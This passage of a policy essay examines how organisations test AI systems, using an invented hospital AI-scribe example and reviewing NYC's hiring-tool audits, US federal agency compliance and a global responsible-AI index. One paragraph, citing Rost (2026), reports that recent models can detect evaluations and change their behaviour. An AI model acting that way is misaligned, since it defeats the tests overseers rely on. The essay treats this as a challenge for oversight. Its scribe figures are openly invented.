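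Hospitals already practise for failures of their electronic records, using paper forms and printed medication lists, but a plan alone is poor protection. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) analysed 76 reports of safety incidents during such failures. In nearly half, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or the hospital did not have one.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies to have exit plans in case they permanently lose technology services that support critical or important functions. They must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. A hospital needs to test working without AI as well as switching to another supplier, since it may have to do either.

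### One scribe at two scales

Suppose the hospital group tries its AI scribe with 50 of its 1,000 doctors before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere. The group sets pass marks for the five tests in advance. The scribe passes all five, and the group extends it to every doctor. Six months later, the group runs the tests again. These figures are invented.

During the pilot, appointments last 17 minutes, including 3 minutes to check the draft. Typists can cover for the scribe. By the second round of tests, the group has laid off its typists, and appointments last 15 minutes, including 1 minute to check the draft.

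| Measure | Pass mark | Pilot, 50 doctors | Full scale, 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients who decline and get an equivalent appointment | At least 90% | 39 of 40 (98%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Planted errors that doctors correct | At least 60% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Typical time to correct a record after an appeal | At most 14 days | 4 days | 46 days |
| Signed notes that the doctor can explain | At least 80% | 84 of 100 (84%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
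| Usual number of patients a doctor can see without the scribe | At least 80% | 20 of 21 (95%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The software is the same in both rounds. What has changed is the hospital around it.

*Refusal* has become harder because each patient who declines the scribe now makes the doctor late. The consultation takes 14 minutes and writing the note by hand takes another 7, so a 15-minute appointment lasts 21 minutes. Some doctors ask the patient to come back another day, and others say the scribe is compulsory.

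*Correction* no longer reduces errors when doctors have a minute per note. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error and doctors introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones. In the pilot, they fixed 28 errors and added about 10, leaving about 22. With a minute per note, they fix 10 and add about 10, so the hospital pays for a check that leaves about 40 errors, as many as before.

*Contestability* has failed because requests for correction arrive faster than the records office can handle them. The pilot produced 5 requests a week, and the office can handle 80. Twenty times as many doctors produce 100 requests a week, so the backlog grows by 20 every week. After 26 weeks it stands at 520 requests, or six and a half weeks' work. The office still corrects nearly every record eventually, so a test that didn't measure delays would have missed the problem.

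*Authorship* has declined because doctors have less time to think about what a note should cover, and because some newer doctors have never written notes any other way.

A doctor with six hours for consultations normally sees 24 patients at 15 minutes each, but sees only 17 on the switch-off day because each appointment takes 21 minutes.

### What a pilot can and cannot reveal

The pilot accurately showed what happens when doctors have three minutes to check a note and a typist down the corridor. The hospital mistakenly treated the results as facts about the scribe alone, when they also depended on those conditions, which the hospital was about to remove.

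A pilot can show whether the off switch works, what kinds of mistakes the software makes and whether doctors can catch them when they have enough time. Failure in a pilot predicts what will happen at full scale more reliably than success does. If doctors miss most planted errors when they have three minutes per note, they are unlikely to do better with one minute.

A careful pilot can miss rare errors. If examiners compare 1,000 notes with the recordings and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (using a 95% confidence interval). In a hospital group that produces 24,000 notes a day, that rate would mean about 72 notes with dangerous mistakes every day.

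Other effects, such as lost skills or a mistake shared by every hospital's software, appear only over time or with many users. The doctors who join a pilot may also be the most enthusiastic, and the provider has a strong incentive to give them excellent support.

A hospital can deal with part of this by testing the conditions it expects later. It could give half of the pilot's doctors one minute per note and no typist, and send the records office 100 practice requests a week for a month. Such a trial would have exposed most of the failures in the table before the typists left. The hospital could then allow the scribe to be used only while doctors have the three minutes and some typists remain, and require managers to rerun the tests before cutting either.

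Some results will go out of date as staff leave, the mix of patients changes, and providers update their models, sometimes without announcing it. The group should therefore repeat the tests at fixed intervals and after any significant change to the software, staffing or appointment length. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat similarly advises departments to repeat its questionnaire, because they can't fully anticipate a system's risks while developing it.

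### How assessments have fared so far

#### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to make employers check an AI tool before using it. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

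For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. So a missing audit may mean that an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool or has concluded that its tool doesn't count, and an applicant can't tell which.

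In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency, a fault that nobody would have found by reading the complaints procedure.

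Even full compliance would do little for the four powers. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. It does not check whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

#### Federal agencies in the United States

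US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards in M-25-21 to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

Some agencies instead changed how a system was classified. FedScoop reports that in April the Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. This may have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't necessarily make important decisions about people. But as in New York, the organisation that would have to follow the rules also decides whether they apply.

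Agencies can also apply for waivers. The National Archives says it will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written explanation, according to the National Law Review. Outsiders can at least question a published waiver more easily than a new label.

#### Governments' scrutiny of their own systems

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers AI policy in 135 countries and jurisdictions, using evidence up to September 2025. Of these, 58% had some policy or law on making AI transparent and explainable. Only 18% required the government to disclose its own AI systems, the lowest figure for any policy area in the index.

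The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where countries had policies in force on the topics the index covers. In developing countries the figure was 45%. They also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries were using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

The index is based on public documents, so it may leave out some of what governments have implemented. It assesses national policies and not individual systems, so a high score doesn't show that a country's hospitals correct their records. The index is better evidence of how rarely governments have promised to open their own systems to scrutiny.

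Disclosure alone may not achieve much either. Canada is one of the few countries with a public register of government AI, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) criticises the register for presenting AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as a way of making decisions that people can contest. The paper warns that such a register could offer "visibility without contestability".

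### Box-ticking and delay

Organisations could turn the five tests into a formality too. A clinic that guesses which patients are testers can treat them better than other patients. Managers who know that the pass mark for catching planted errors is 60% may train doctors to spot the kinds that testers usually plant. Tests of behaviour are harder to fake than written descriptions, but people adapt to any measure that affects their budget.

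AI systems may also adapt to tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure is then no longer an adequate remedy, because even full access to a model's inner workings doesn't establish how it will behave in use. The paper's wider comparison of six governance arrangements depends on one analyst's ratings, and Rost presents the patterns it finds as hypotheses. A hospital should test its AI systems during ordinary work, when neither the staff nor the model can easily tell that a test is under way.

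It also matters who runs the tests. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only if independent bodies with enough money and expertise support it. An outside tester could choose the planted errors, keep them secret and publish the results, including the failures. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, explains how to do the written part of an assessment, mainly for public authorities.

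If a tool works well, delay is the more serious drawback. Suppose the scribe saves each doctor half an hour a day. Keeping it from the other 950 doctors for another three months, or about 60 working days, would waste 28,500 hours of their time. Patients would lose appointments as a result, and a report on the harms of AI would not include those losses.

The hospital group can avoid much of that loss. It can reserve the full set of tests for systems that are about to become the default, since a doctor who dislikes an optional search tool can close it. It can also expand in stages, from 50 doctors to 300 and then to 1,000. Holding back 700 doctors instead of 950 for those three months reduces the loss to 21,000 hours. The middle stage is most informative if it includes at least one hospital that already works as the whole group will work later, with no typists and shorter appointments.

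Testing can also make people more willing to use a system. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments and ways to appeal contribute disproportionately to trust in government AI. That is plausible, though a hospital that publishes failures is unlikely to reassure anyone in the short run. Postponing the rules also carries risks. When the EU delayed its high-risk requirements, ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warned that providers would probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the requirements applied.

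Organisations rarely reopen a decision once a system is running, and expiry dates are a way to address this. The certificates in Saparning's proposal expire, and regulators can revoke them earlier after a serious incident. A hospital could adopt the same rule for itself, so that permission to use the scribe lapses after a year unless the scribe passes the five tests again. Managers would then have to justify keeping the scribe, instead of leaving critics to argue for its removal.

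But an expiry date is a credible threat only if the hospital can manage without the system. In the example, once the scribe was in use at full scale, doctors could see only 17 of their usual 24 patients on a day without it. Letting permission lapse would mean cancelling nearly three in ten appointments, so the group would almost certainly extend it, whatever the other tests had found. The group should run a switch-off day under full-scale conditions before its typists leave, and keep enough typists to pass the next one.
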